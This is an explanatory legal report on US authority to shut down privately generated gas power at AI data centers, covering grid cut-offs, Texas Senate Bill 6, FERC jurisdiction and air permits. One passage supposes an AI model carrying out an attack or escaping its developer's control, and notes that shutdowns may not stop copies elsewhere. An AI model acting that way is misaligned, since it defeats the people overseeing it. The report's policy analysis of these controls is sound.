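# Legal authority to order the shutdown of privately generated power at data centers

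## How data centers power themselves and what a shutdown order is

A data center is a building or campus full of computers and the equipment that cools them. Until recently, its operator almost always bought electricity from the local utility and kept diesel generators for outages. Since 2024, a growing number of developers, most of them building for AI companies, have put up their own power plants at or near the site. The electricity from these plants is called self-supplied power, and nearly all of it comes from natural gas. A shutdown order is a legally binding instruction from an agency, minister or court to stop running one of these power plants or the data center it supplies.

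Developers build their own plants mainly to save time. Before a grid operator connects a load of several hundred megawatts, it has to study the effect on the network, and somebody has to build the lines and transformers. The wait in northern Virginia is now as long as seven years, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the research firm Cleanview. The survey puts the revenue of an AI data center at $10 to $12 million a year per megawatt. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a private plant for a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, roughly one large nuclear reactor) of computing costs about $5 billion, which half a year's revenue would cover at Cleanview's figures.

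Avoiding regulation is a lesser motive for going off-grid, but it is directly relevant to shutdown orders. In *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a March 2026 guide from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the head of a Texas electricity services company links interest in off-grid sites partly to a 2025 state law. That law tightened oversight of large grid customers and provides for cutting them off in an emergency. She says large companies will spend money to face less regulatory intervention.

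### Four arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, the grid supplies the whole load and on-site generators stand idle until it fails. Digital Realty's ACC9 data center in Ashburn, Virginia, ran its diesel generators in early July 2026, when a heat wave pushed the regional grid close to its limits, according to the news story *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center*. Virginia data centers have over 13,000 permitted backup generators, according to *Data Center Siting & Transparency*, a Virginia Conservation Network advocacy paper that draws on state records. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reported that the US Energy Department has identified more than 35 gigawatts of backup power at data centers and industrial sites.

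Behind-the-meter generation is on the customer's side of the utility meter, and the site may still have a grid connection. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI, ten gas turbines supply 360 megawatts, and Crusoe plans about a gigawatt. Thomas expects the turbines to power AI training until the grid connection is expanded, and then to go on standby.

The effect of ordering the turbines at a site like this to shut down depends on how much power its grid connection can import. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center with 1,200 megawatts of its own generation. If the connection can import 1,000 megawatts, the operator can lose every turbine and buy all its power from the grid. If the limit is 250 megawatts, the operator has to shut down at least 750 megawatts of load or supply it from another source. Some sites can export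 power to the grid but not import it. These sites may look independent, but they are still electrically part of the grid.

The power plant can also be in a different state from the data center, so that officials in one state regulate the generators and officials in the other regulate the building. Colossus 2, a data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. Its power plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Holbrook and colleagues point out that this moved air permitting to Mississippi from Shelby County, Tennessee, which had permitted the turbines at the older Colossus 1. The Southaven turbines are now the subject of a federal lawsuit.

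An islanded campus has no electrical connection to the public grid. Engineers also use the word for a site that has temporarily opened its breaker but still has a utility connection on the other side. An example of a fully islanded campus is a 132-megawatt site in Sterling, Virginia, which Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* identifies as the first data center in the state to run entirely off the grid. According to a summary by the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2026), the permit application covered eight gas turbines, forty emergency diesels and two engines for starting the plant without outside power. The emergency diesels total 110 megawatts, more than the 96 megawatts of computing capacity.

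In July 2026 the turbines at Sterling went down, and the reserve diesels kept the data center running for nearly 24 hours. If a shutdown order had covered only the turbines, the data center would presumably have kept running on the diesels too.

Much larger islanded sites are planned. Amazon has bought a site in West Texas with a permit for 35 turbines and up to 7.65 gigawatts. *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the site will start with no connection to the Texas grid, but Amazon says the campus is designed to switch to grid service later. Vantage plans the same at Sterling, and Colossus 1, which began off the grid, has since connected to it. Islanding looks temporary for many of these sites, so a utility or grid operator may regain after a few years any powers it loses at the start.

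### The machines

Data centers that power themselves rely mostly on gas turbines and reciprocating engines. The turbines are often aircraft engines adapted to generate electricity, and some arrive on trailers. The reciprocating engines are large and similar to those in trucks and ships. According to Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, simple-cycle turbines (which make no use of their waste heat) account for about 46% of planned capacity, reciprocating engines for 34%, and fuel cells (which make electricity from gas without burning it) for 14%. These shares are rough because developers have identified equipment for only about 30% of the planned capacity.

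Many plants consist of many small units. Stargate Frontier, another Texas campus for OpenAI, has a permit for 620 engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts. Some engines of this class can start in under ten seconds without outside power. Because the engines are technically easy to switch off and on again, a shutdown order has to remain binding on the owner after they stop.

Batteries smooth the sharp swings in demand that AI training causes, but they can replace a power plant only briefly. At Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, the batteries could deliver 339 megawatts for two hours. Reactors built for a data center campus exist only as plans. Fermi America, a Texas developer, has announced four, which Thomas judges to be years away from permits. The company's first two gigawatts are all gas-fired.

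### What runs and what is only planned

In July 2026 Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported Cleanview's count of 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Very little of it was running. The breakdown in Thomas's survey was:

| Status, mid-2026 | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 |
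| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 |

By October developers had announced more than 100 gas plants with a combined capacity of over 115 gigawatts. Cleanview's figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) were 15.8 gigawatts under construction and 4.9 operating. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, wrote that construction had roughly quadrupled since June, but four times June's 1.1 gigawatts is only 4.4. Part of the jump is probably a change in counting, since Cleanview rebuilt its tracker that month to follow each generating unit. The 15.8 figure is still plausible, because Martos (2026) found 16.9 gigawatts under construction in August using a separate database from the research group Global Energy Monitor.

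Martos also counts 189 gigawatts at all stages of development, including plants dedicated to data centers as well as those behind the meter. More than half of those projects have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Risk analysts at Occam Edge, cited by Axios, track only 12 projects, totaling 10.6 gigawatts, where on-site power is the main supply. Their count is the most useful here because a shutdown order against the generators has the most effect where the operator has no other source of power.

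Almost 90% of the on-site power projects that the consultancy BloombergNEF found worldwide were in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Texas has the most planned capacity.

### Why a government might want the power off

Pollution is the usual complaint. Gas plants emit fine particles, nitrogen oxides and toxic compounds such as formaldehyde, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). Backup diesel generators can be even worse for neighbors. During the Sterling outage, one resident left home because of the fumes and measured 60 decibels at the property line, above the county's night limit of 55, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*.

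In a shortage, if a campus can export power to the grid, the grid operator would want its turbines running and its computers off. Shutting down an islanded campus supplies no electricity to anyone else, but it does free gas. This matters in a cold spell, because about 60% of American households use gas for heating and cooking.

An accident, such as a fire, a gas leak or a failing machine, could also justify a shutdown order that lasts only until someone fixes the problem. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported in October 2026 that developers without their own maintenance expertise were calling power companies for help with broken turbines.

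The remaining reason for a shutdown order is danger from the AI systems inside the data center. A government might conclude that a model was carrying out an attack, or that its developer had lost control of it, and that cutting the power was the surest way to stop it. Congress did not have this danger in mind when it passed the Federal Power Act in 1935 or the Clean Air Act in 1970, so an official would have to use a legal authority meant for something else or find a law aimed at the data center itself. Cutting the power also may not end the danger, because training runs save their progress and can resume after an interruption, and shutting down one campus does not affect copies of a model elsewhere.

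### Ordering, cutting off and taking over

A government can shut down a data center in more than one way. It can order the owner to stop, under threat of fines or contempt of court. The owner's staff then turn the machines off, so the speed of the shutdown depends on how willing the owner is to comply.

A shutdown order can instead cut off an input, by having a pipeline company close a valve or a utility disconnect a customer that still has a grid connection. This doesn't require the owner's consent, but its effect depends on how much fuel is stored on site. Holbrook and colleagues mention stored liquefied gas and generators that can burn a second fuel as ways for a plant to survive a pipeline failure, and suppliers already truck compressed gas to sites whose pipelines are unfinished. A plant with those provisions could keep running for a while after the valve closed.

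Taking control goes further than ordering a shutdown, because officials or people they appoint enter the site and work the switches themselves. They need legal authority to be there and someone who knows how to run the plant.

Four questions help to distinguish a legal power that would work in practice from one that would mainly have no practical effect. The first is who holds it. At Colossus 2, authority over air permits changed when the plant was built across the state line. The second is what must be true before the holder may act, such as a broken permit limit, an emergency or a court finding. The third is how long the power takes to have an effect, including the time for notice, hearings and appeals. The fourth is what physically stops. At Sterling, an order might shut down eight turbines and leave every computer running.

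### Federal, state and local authority

In the United States, federal, state and local governments draw their authority from different sources. Congress can legislate only under powers listed in the Constitution, chiefly the power to regulate interstate commerce. States have a general power to protect health and safety, and counties and cities have the powers their state gives them. A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. An agency at any level has only the powers that a statute gives it, so even an official who is certain that a plant is dangerous needs a provision that permits a shutdown order and must meet that provision's conditions.

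Several of these bodies can have authority over one campus at once. The federal Environmental Protection Agency sets the core air standards, while state and local authorities usually issue the permits. Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in New Mexico, needs a federal order for the pipeline that would supply its fuel cells. The state's top land official rejected that pipeline in July 2026, and the rejection could contribute to a delay of years.

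Events in Texas that autumn showed the power and limits of a governor's instruction. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental commission to issue no permits to data center projects until other agencies had finished their reviews (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Some construction permits still went through an automated filing system, and the commission had to suspend 17 of them. Abbott lost the election on November 3, and by November 16 the commission was issuing permits again. Within the week it approved about 5 gigawatts of on-site gas plants, bringing the Texas total to about 26 gigawatts (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*).

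Abbott's directive to the commission covered only future permits and did not order any running generator to stop. Most political efforts elsewhere also target future development. New York's governor imposed a moratorium in July on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 40 of them in favor of restrictions or against development. Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and can replace Abbott's directives that day, but new legislation would generally have to wait until September. Hinojosa wants a moratorium on new permits, but told Fox News in November that she has no power to stop data centers that already have permits.

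## What utilities and grid operators can do, and what is lost off the grid

A data center that buys all its electricity from the grid can lose that supply within minutes, whatever permits it holds. The cut-off involves the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, and the local utility, which owns the wires and breakers that connect each customer. The grid operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) in most of Texas, and PJM Interconnection in Virginia, Ohio and all or part of eleven other states.

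### From the control room to the breaker

When supply runs short, the grid operator calls up reserve power plants and pays some customers to use less. If that is not enough, it orders load shedding. The operator normally has no switch at the data center, so it tells each utility how many megawatts to drop, and the utility decides which circuits to open. In Texas, *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.076* (Public.Law) bases each utility's share on its past peak demand in each season. A campus of several hundred megawatts usually has its own substation, and the utility can open the breakers there without blacking out the neighbors.

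Mandatory reliability standards require the utility to obey the grid operator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, approves them. A utility may refuse an instruction only if carrying it out is physically impossible or would violate a safety, equipment or legal requirement. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

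The data center's obligations to the utility come mainly from the tariff, the published prices and conditions that govern the utility's service. Tariffs typically let the utility interrupt service during a grid emergency, if a customer's equipment is dangerous, or, after notice, if a customer has not paid. An interconnection agreement adds site-specific terms, such as the most power the site may draw and who operates the breaker. If the data center's staff ignore an instruction to reduce demand, the utility can disconnect the site without the owner's cooperation.

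These powers protect the grid and the utility's business. They do not let a utility cut off a customer because an official objects to what the customer does with the electricity. Utilities generally must serve anyone who meets the tariff's terms, and they may not discriminate unduly between customers. If a governor asked a utility to disconnect a data center because its generators were polluting the air, or because an AI model inside it was dangerous, the utility would need an order from someone with legal authority over that problem. Without one, it could face a claim that it had broken its own tariff. The grid operator could act if the data center's demand were swinging sharply enough to threaten the network, but only while the threat lasted.

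Grid operators' authority over equipment on the customer's side of the breaker is more contested. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported that Coleman, who represents large power users, threatened to sue if new Texas standards substantively affected her members. She argued that ERCOT lacked the expertise to set requirements for gas export terminals or chip factories. An analyst at the state's utility commission compared the standards to rules on home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating them.

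Even an undisputed cut-off stops only the grid supply, and the site can run on its backup generators for as long as it has fuel. The grid operator counts this as a success, because the site no longer draws power from the grid.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further than most states in writing the cut-off into law before a data center connects. Governor Abbott signed *S.B. No. 6* in June 2025, and opponents of its disconnection provision nicknamed it the "kill switch" bill. The law is best known for its 75-megawatt threshold, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas may lower. That threshold does not apply to every part of the law, as the table shows.

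| Provision | Sites it covers | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection equipment | Loads at transmission voltage connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities | The utility can cut the load during load shedding |
| Backup or curtailment | Sites that requested a new or expanded connection above the 75 MW threshold and have qualifying on-site generation | ERCOT can have the utility require the site to run its generators or reduce demand |
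| Sharing a connection with an existing power plant | New loads above the threshold, paired with a plant registered as stand-alone by September 1, 2025 | The commission can refuse the arrangement or attach conditions, including cuts in demand |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | ERCOT can call for cuts with at least 24 hours' notice |

The disconnection provision requires each utility to have a protocol for cutting the load and to install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" to coordinate the disconnection. The statute does not set a deadline in minutes or specify who operates the switch. It allows disconnection only for firm load shed, meaning involuntary cuts to customers who are entitled to continuous service. An official could not rely on this law to use the equipment for any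 other reason.

ERCOT can use the backup provision only after deploying all available market services except those that stabilize the grid's frequency. The customer then chooses between running its own generators and using less power, so its computers may keep running. The provision does not authorize anyone to exceed an emissions limit. If a site has used all the hours its air permit allows for diesel generators, its only lawful choice is to reduce demand.

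The statutory definition of backup is broader than the ordinary one. It covers on-site generation that cannot export to the grid and can serve at least half of the site's demand, however often it runs. A row of gas turbines that powers a campus every day could therefore count as backup, unless it can also sell power to the grid.

The commission has written the main rules for connecting these customers. In April it published its rule on sharing a connection with an existing plant (Texas Register, 2026), and on September 18 it adopted general connection standards. These standards were softer than its March proposal, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The commission dropped a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and kept the statutory minimum of $100,000 for an initial study. A customer can also fall 24 months behind schedule before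 its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT (Novaknown, *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid*, 2026). These changes affect the price of a connection but do not weaken the backup provision, which the statute requires the commission to include.

New connections have been on hold since August, when Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in ERCOT's queue. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The queue totaled 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served. A long hold gives developers another reason to start operating off the grid.

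### A wind farm and two data centers

In July 2026 the commission decided how much of a site it could require to shut down. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the case as the first test of the law. It concerned the 265.5-megawatt Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, wanted to put a 260-megawatt AI data center behind the wind farm's grid connection for a project with Google. A neighboring 265-megawatt Crusoe data center was already under an order to stop using power within 30 minutes in an emergency.

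ERCOT asked for the same condition on the new building, which brought the total to 525.5 megawatts. The companies objected that this was about twice what the wind farm could produce. They argued that the law let the commission make up only for the generation the grid would lose. ERCOT answered that developers could otherwise pair a huge data center with a token generator and leave most of the demand beyond its control.

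The commission agreed with ERCOT. If one building stopped and the other did not, the second would use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid. Crusoe also warned that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. The data center gets no payment for stopping, and ERCOT must give 60 minutes' notice only "when practicable." The conditions, which the commission will review after three to five years, bind later owners.

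This is a strong power by the standards of utility law, and Wilden (2026) suggested in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the order could become a template for other large sites. The order requires the data center to disconnect fully from ERCOT's system, but Crusoe is also building 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines at the wider site. If disconnecting is enough to comply, the operator could in principle build a way to switch the computers to turbine power and keep them running while the grid receives the wind power.

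Many sites fall outside some or all of Senate Bill 6. Its connection standards and load-shedding provisions apply only in ERCOT's region, which excludes El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas. The bill does not require loads that connected before 2026 to install disconnection equipment. The review in the Goodnight case applies only to existing power plants, so it does not cover most of the gas plants that developers are building for data centers. A campus with a new plant must still meet the general standards if it asks for a large enough grid connection.

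A campus that does not request a grid connection avoids nearly all of this. ERCOT told Utility Dive in June 2026 that "truly islanded" facilities would generally fall outside its connection process, though they might still have to register with the commission. The state would know about a registered plant, but ERCOT would still have no breaker to open. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute rule could encourage developers to build fully islanded sites.

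### Why the powers stop at the island's edge

The Federal Power Act gives FERC jurisdiction over transmitting electricity in interstate commerce and over selling it wholesale across state lines, meaning to a buyer who will resell it. Colwell (2026), in *Structuring Behind-the-Meter Generation To Manage FERC Jurisdiction*, explains what this means for a 200-megawatt gas plant beside a data center.

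If one company owns both the power plant and the data center and has no grid connection, it doesn't sell power or transmit it across the grid, so FERC has no jurisdiction. If a separate company owns the plant and sells all the power to the data center, the sale should count as retail because the data center consumes what it buys, so states would regulate it. Colwell is more cautious about this arrangement because FERC looks at the substance of a deal as well as its form. FERC could have jurisdiction if the data center resold some of the power or the plant sent its surplus to the grid. A developer can ask FERC for a ruling in advance, which typically takes six to twelve months.

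A government that wants to shut down an off-grid plant loses little by not having FERC's authority over it, because the Federal Power Act generally denies FERC jurisdiction over facilities that generate electricity. FERC ordinarily regulates prices and terms of service. A company that sold wholesale power without permission might have to pay refunds and penalties, which could make its plant unprofitable, but that is a slow and indirect way to shut it down. The Energy Secretary's emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Act raise separate questions.

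Reliability standards have a different legal basis and apply more widely. They bind users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, including those in ERCOT, the Texas grid, where most of FERC's other powers do not apply. But the Act defines the bulk power system in terms of an interconnected transmission network. A plant with no path to that network cannot destabilize it, and grid operators have no reason under the standards to send the plant instructions.

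Whether state utility law applies to a power supplier depends on who receives the power. The Texas Legislature exempts a person who supplies electricity only to itself, its employees or its tenants, as long as nobody resells it or passes it on. An AI company that owns its turbines easily qualifies. A developer that leases a building to an AI company may qualify as a landlord if the electricity really is part of the tenancy. Colwell warns that courts or commissions in several states have treated separately metered and billed electricity as a regulated sale.

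A utility's one remaining option is to complain to the state commission that an off-grid supplier is making unauthorized retail sales or has invaded the utility's exclusive territory. If the commission agreed, it could presumably order the sales to stop. The parties might then move the plant and the data center into a single company and keep running the same turbines.

The physical loss matters more than these legal ones. A utility employee can disconnect a data center from the grid even if its owner refuses to cooperate, but the owner of an islanded data center controls every breaker. Islanded plants also need spare generators because they have no grid to fall back on. Colwell puts the usual excess capacity at 15 to 30 percent of expected average consumption, or 75 to 150 megawatts for a 500-megawatt data center. An order that shut down only a few turbines might therefore leave all the computers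 running.

Colwell recommends starting as an island and connecting to the grid later, as Amazon and Vantage plan to do. Once the connection is live, the tariff and reliability standards apply, and the utility can open its breaker. In Texas the utility would have to install the disconnection equipment first.

### Sites that keep a connection

Behind-the-meter plants with a grid connection are the harder case, and FERC has spent the past year on them. In December 2025 it ruled that PJM's tariff lacked clear terms for data centers that share a grid connection with a generator, and it ordered PJM to write them. Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* describes the industry's earlier dispute over whether FERC had jurisdiction and what these customers should pay to use the grid.

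The new terms let a customer contract for a fixed maximum of grid power instead of service for its whole load. PJM plans its network to supply that amount if the service is firm, but can interrupt non-firm service when the network is short of capacity. An interim service covers customers waiting for new lines or transformers. In June 2026 FERC sent parts of the scheme back for more work, and none of the services was "fully finalized" then, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

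Suppose a campus needs 1,000 megawatts, generates 800 itself and has a contract for 200 from the grid. PJM can cut off the 200. While the turbines are synchronized with the grid through a closed breaker, PJM may also be able to instruct their operator to change output or disconnect, if the plant is large enough to fall under the reliability standards. After the breaker opens, a plant designed to run as an island can keep supplying 800 megawatts of computing. Under the new terms, PJM therefore knows how much demand it can remove from the grid in an emergency, but the terms do not give it a way to turn the data center off.

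FERC is now extending this work beyond PJM. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked it to consider national rules for connecting large loads, and FERC responded in April 2026 with its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026). In June it opened a separate case for each grid operator under its jurisdiction instead of imposing a single national tariff. Each operator has to justify its existing terms or propose new ones, so the terms on which an operator can interrupt a data center may differ by region. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that similar case-by-case proceedings have limited litigation in the past.

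Analysts interviewed for *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple* (Davidson, 2026) said nobody had tested whether the federal government could claim unlimited power to regulate data centers. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expected states and FERC to claim authority over the same situations and the courts to settle the disputes.

### Laws that free off-grid suppliers

Several states have resolved some of the remaining doubt in the developers' favor. Under New Hampshire's House Bill 672, enacted in 2025, a company that supplies electricity without connecting to the grid is not a public utility, so it does not need state utility regulators to approve its prices or service. Utah's Senate Bill 132, from the same year, lets a private supplier serve customers with new demand of 100 megawatts or more through a system separate from the utility's.

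Other states have exemptions that do not require isolation from the grid. Ohio's House Bill 15 allows commercial and industrial customers to take power from a plant on their own side of the meter, even if another company owns it, as long as the electricity does not travel over the utility's lines. Oklahoma's Senate Bill 480 gives a similar exemption to large users that generate their own power from natural gas. Customers under either law can keep a utility connection, which the utility can still cut by opening its breaker.

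All four laws weaken the complaint that an off-grid supplier is an unlicensed utility, which makes a state commission less likely to order the supplier to stop selling. They generally leave environmental and safety law in place. A state cannot waive the federal Clean Air Act, and a plant that is no longer a public utility must still comply with fire codes and workplace safety rules. In Ohio, a large plant also needs a certificate from the state's Power Siting Board, which can attach conditions to the certificate.

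West Virginia's House Bill 2014 of 2025 created special districts for data centers and the power plants that serve them, and largely removed those plants from the utility commission's control. It also bars counties and cities from applying their own zoning, noise and lighting rules there. State and federal air permits still apply, but counties have lost their usual means of acting against a loud or badly placed generator in these districts. Of the five laws, this one takes the most authority from officials who might want a plant shut down, because local noise and land-use rules can otherwise apply to an islanded plant as easily as to any other building.

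In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the DATA Act, which would create a category of "consumer-regulated" electric utilities. These utilities would be disconnected from the grid and exempt from federal electricity regulation. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would change little for a company that owns both its turbines and its computers, since FERC has no jurisdiction over such a site now. Independent power companies that sell to data centers would gain more, because they would no longer have to worry about how FERC might classify the sale. The effect on shutdown orders would depend on how widely the exemption applied. If it covered the whole Federal Power Act, it would also remove the Energy Secretary's emergency powers over these plants. The Clean Air Act would still apply, since the exemption would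 cover only electricity regulation.

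## Refusing, suspending and revoking air permits

A gas turbine needs an air permit because of its exhaust, whether or not its electricity reaches the public grid. This makes the Clean Air Act the most widely applicable source of authority over self-supplied power. Regulators have the most leverage before construction and against plants that lack a required permit. They have a much harder time stopping a plant that has the right permit and complies with it.

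### Permits to build and permits to operate

Each state carries out the Act through an implementation plan, and the parts that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves have the force of federal law. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues the permits in Texas.

A developer needs a preconstruction permit before building a plant. If the plant would be a major source, the application goes through the New Source Review program. The developer needs a "prevention of significant deterioration" (PSD) permit where the local air meets federal standards, and must install the best available pollution controls, taking cost into account. If the air fails a standard, the controls must match the lowest emission rate anyone has achieved, whatever the cost, and the developer must pay for emission cuts elsewhere in the region. Smaller plants need only a minor-source permit, and states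 have wide freedom to set its requirements.

Major sources also need an operating permit under Title V of the Act. This permit collects all of a plant's air pollution requirements in one document and lasts up to five years. Federal rules generally let the owner of a new plant apply as late as 12 months after starting it, so there may be no operating permit to revoke during that first year.

Hester (2026), in *The Great Power Secession*, describes three levels of air permitting in Texas. The permit by rule is the least demanding and is for equipment that meets preset conditions. It can cover more than 150 megawatts of emergency diesel generators at one site. The standard permit is next, and a generating plant can get one within weeks. Neighbors get no individual notice or hearing for either permit. Full review is the most demanding, but even under it the commission reportedly approved a 519-megawatt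 engine plant three weeks after the application.

### Potential to emit

The type of permit a plant needs depends on its potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release if it ran continuously for a year. Pollution controls and caps on operating hours lower this figure only if regulators can enforce them.

In a clean-air area, the threshold for a PSD permit is 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides for simple-cycle turbines, and 100 tons for plants that also use their waste heat to drive a steam turbine. In San Antonio, where EPA classifies the ozone problem as "serious," the threshold for nitrogen oxides is 50 tons. Title V usually applies at 100 tons of any regulated pollutant, or 10 tons of a single hazardous one such as formaldehyde.

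For example, a 30-megawatt simple-cycle turbine might burn 300 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas an hour. Manufacturers guarantee a nitrogen oxide level of 25 parts per million in the exhaust of most trailer-mounted turbines. At that level, which equals about 0.092 pounds per million Btu, the turbine would emit 27.6 pounds an hour, or about 121 tons a year if it ran all 8,760 hours.

| Plant | Potential nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Over 250 tons? |
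|---|---|---|
| 2 turbines, no limits | 242 | No |
| 3 turbines, no limits | 363 | Yes |
| 10 turbines, no limits | 1,209 | Yes |
| 10 turbines, each capped at 1,800 hours a year | 248 | No |
| 10 turbines with catalysts that remove 90% | 121 | No |

The cap on hours would keep ten turbines below the threshold, but each could run for only 75 days a year, too few for a main power supply. Catalysts are the practical choice. With them, the plant becomes a source that regulators call synthetic minor, meaning it could exceed the threshold but has accepted enforceable limits that prevent it. In San Antonio the same ten turbines would still be a major source.

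The NAACP is suing xAI over 27 turbines in Mississippi, and Development Docket's *NAACP Sues xAI Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines Powering Memphis-Area Data Center* (2026) puts their potential emissions at over 1,700 tons a year. At the average per turbine, four would be enough to exceed the major-source threshold. Wayne D'Angelo, an environmental lawyer quoted in Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers’ Air Pollution*, said most data centers that generate their own power likely need major-source permits.

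### Refusing a permit

A power plant is easiest to stop before it is built, but an agency can refuse an air permit only for a reason under air pollution law, such as inadequate emission controls or a predicted breach of an air quality standard. Texas law requires the state's environmental commission to grant a permit when the application meets the statutory requirements.

Pacifico Energy went through this system to get what it says is the largest permit for power generation in the United States, for a West Texas site that Amazon later bought. In February 2026 the commission approved the second largest, for 90 turbines at Fermi America's Project Matador near Amarillo. A month later Fermi applied for another five gigawatts.

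Ranchers and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had asked for a contested case hearing, a trial-like proceeding before an administrative judge, on the Amarillo project. The commissioners refused, against the advice of the agency's own public interest counsel, according to a longer version of Hester's article published by the University of Houston Law Center. A hearing would have been hard for the opponents to win anyway. Since 2015, Texas law has treated the draft permit as initial proof that the application is lawful, so opponents have to produce evidence against it.

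Opponents who are refused a hearing can go to court. In 2023 a Texas judge overturned another company's permit, Max Midstream's, partly because the commission had denied a hearing, but that judgment is on appeal. A developer might finish its plant before a case like this ends.

EPA can also overrule a state that issues a permit without adequate pollution controls. The Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska made its own electricity, and in 1999 the state approved another diesel generator there without the catalytic controls that EPA considered necessary. EPA ordered the company not to build it. In *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld EPA's authority by five votes to four, and being off the grid did not exempt the mine. But EPA issued the order before the generator was running, and the litigation took about four years.

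### Taking away a valid permit

Under 40 CFR 70.7, the federal rule on changing Title V permits, an agency must reopen a permit if it contains a material mistake or relies on inaccurate statements, or if the agency has to revise or revoke it to make the plant comply with the Act. New legal requirements can also be a reason to reopen a permit. Reopening affects only the parts of the permit that gave cause for it. For example, if the limit for one turbine is wrong, the agency corrects that limit and the other turbines keep running. Separately, any breach of the permit is a ground for terminating it.

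The state must usually give the owner at least 30 days' notice before starting the process, though it can shorten this in an emergency. It then follows the same steps as for a new permit: a draft, at least 30 days for public comment, a chance to request a hearing, and 45 days for EPA to review the result. Even if nobody objects, this takes about four months.

When EPA starts the process, it takes longer:

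1. EPA notifies the state and the owner that it has found cause.
2. The state has 90 days to propose what to do, and EPA can allow 90 more if it needs more information from the owner.
3. EPA has 90 days to review the proposal.
4. If EPA objects, the state has 90 days to resolve the objection.
5. If the state fails to do so, EPA can terminate the permit itself after at least 30 days' notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

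The periods add up to 300 days, not counting extensions or appeals. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives EPA up to 18 months to decide an ordinary application where it runs the permit program itself.

Preconstruction permits can be even harder to take away. Under 40 CFR 124.5, an EPA-issued PSD permit ends only if it expires because construction stalled or if EPA rescinds it at the owner's request under a narrow procedure. EPA has no general power to revoke one for cause. States that issue their own permits can have broader rules.

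Texas law lets the state's environmental commission suspend or revoke an air permit after notice and a hearing. The power comes from section 7.302 of the Texas Water Code, which covers air permits despite its name. One ground is a breach of the permit, if revocation is necessary to protect air quality, health or the environment. Others include a record of violations at the site in the past five years and misleading the commission to get the permit. An administrative judge normally hears the evidence and proposes a decision, the commissioners vote on it, and the owner can then go to court. One to three years seems a realistic guess for a contested case against a well-funded owner.

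The owner of a compliant plant has strong defenses. A Title V permit can include a "permit shield," which means that obeying the permit counts as obeying the air pollution requirements it covers. The agency must show a reason to revoke the permit, and the plant can normally keep running while the case continues.

Danger from an AI system is not one of these grounds. The grounds in the federal rule all concern air pollution requirements. The Texas wording also covers protecting health, but only after a breach of the permit and only for the purposes of the laws the commission administers. A court would probably overturn a revocation based on what the computers were doing, because the legislature has not authorized the agency to consider that.

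An official worried about AI could look for a genuine air violation instead. Finding one might not be difficult, because Title V plants must report any departures from their permits at least every six months, and a plant with hundreds of engines is likely to have some. The remedy would still have to fit the violation, so a late test report would not justify shutting down a 600-engine plant.

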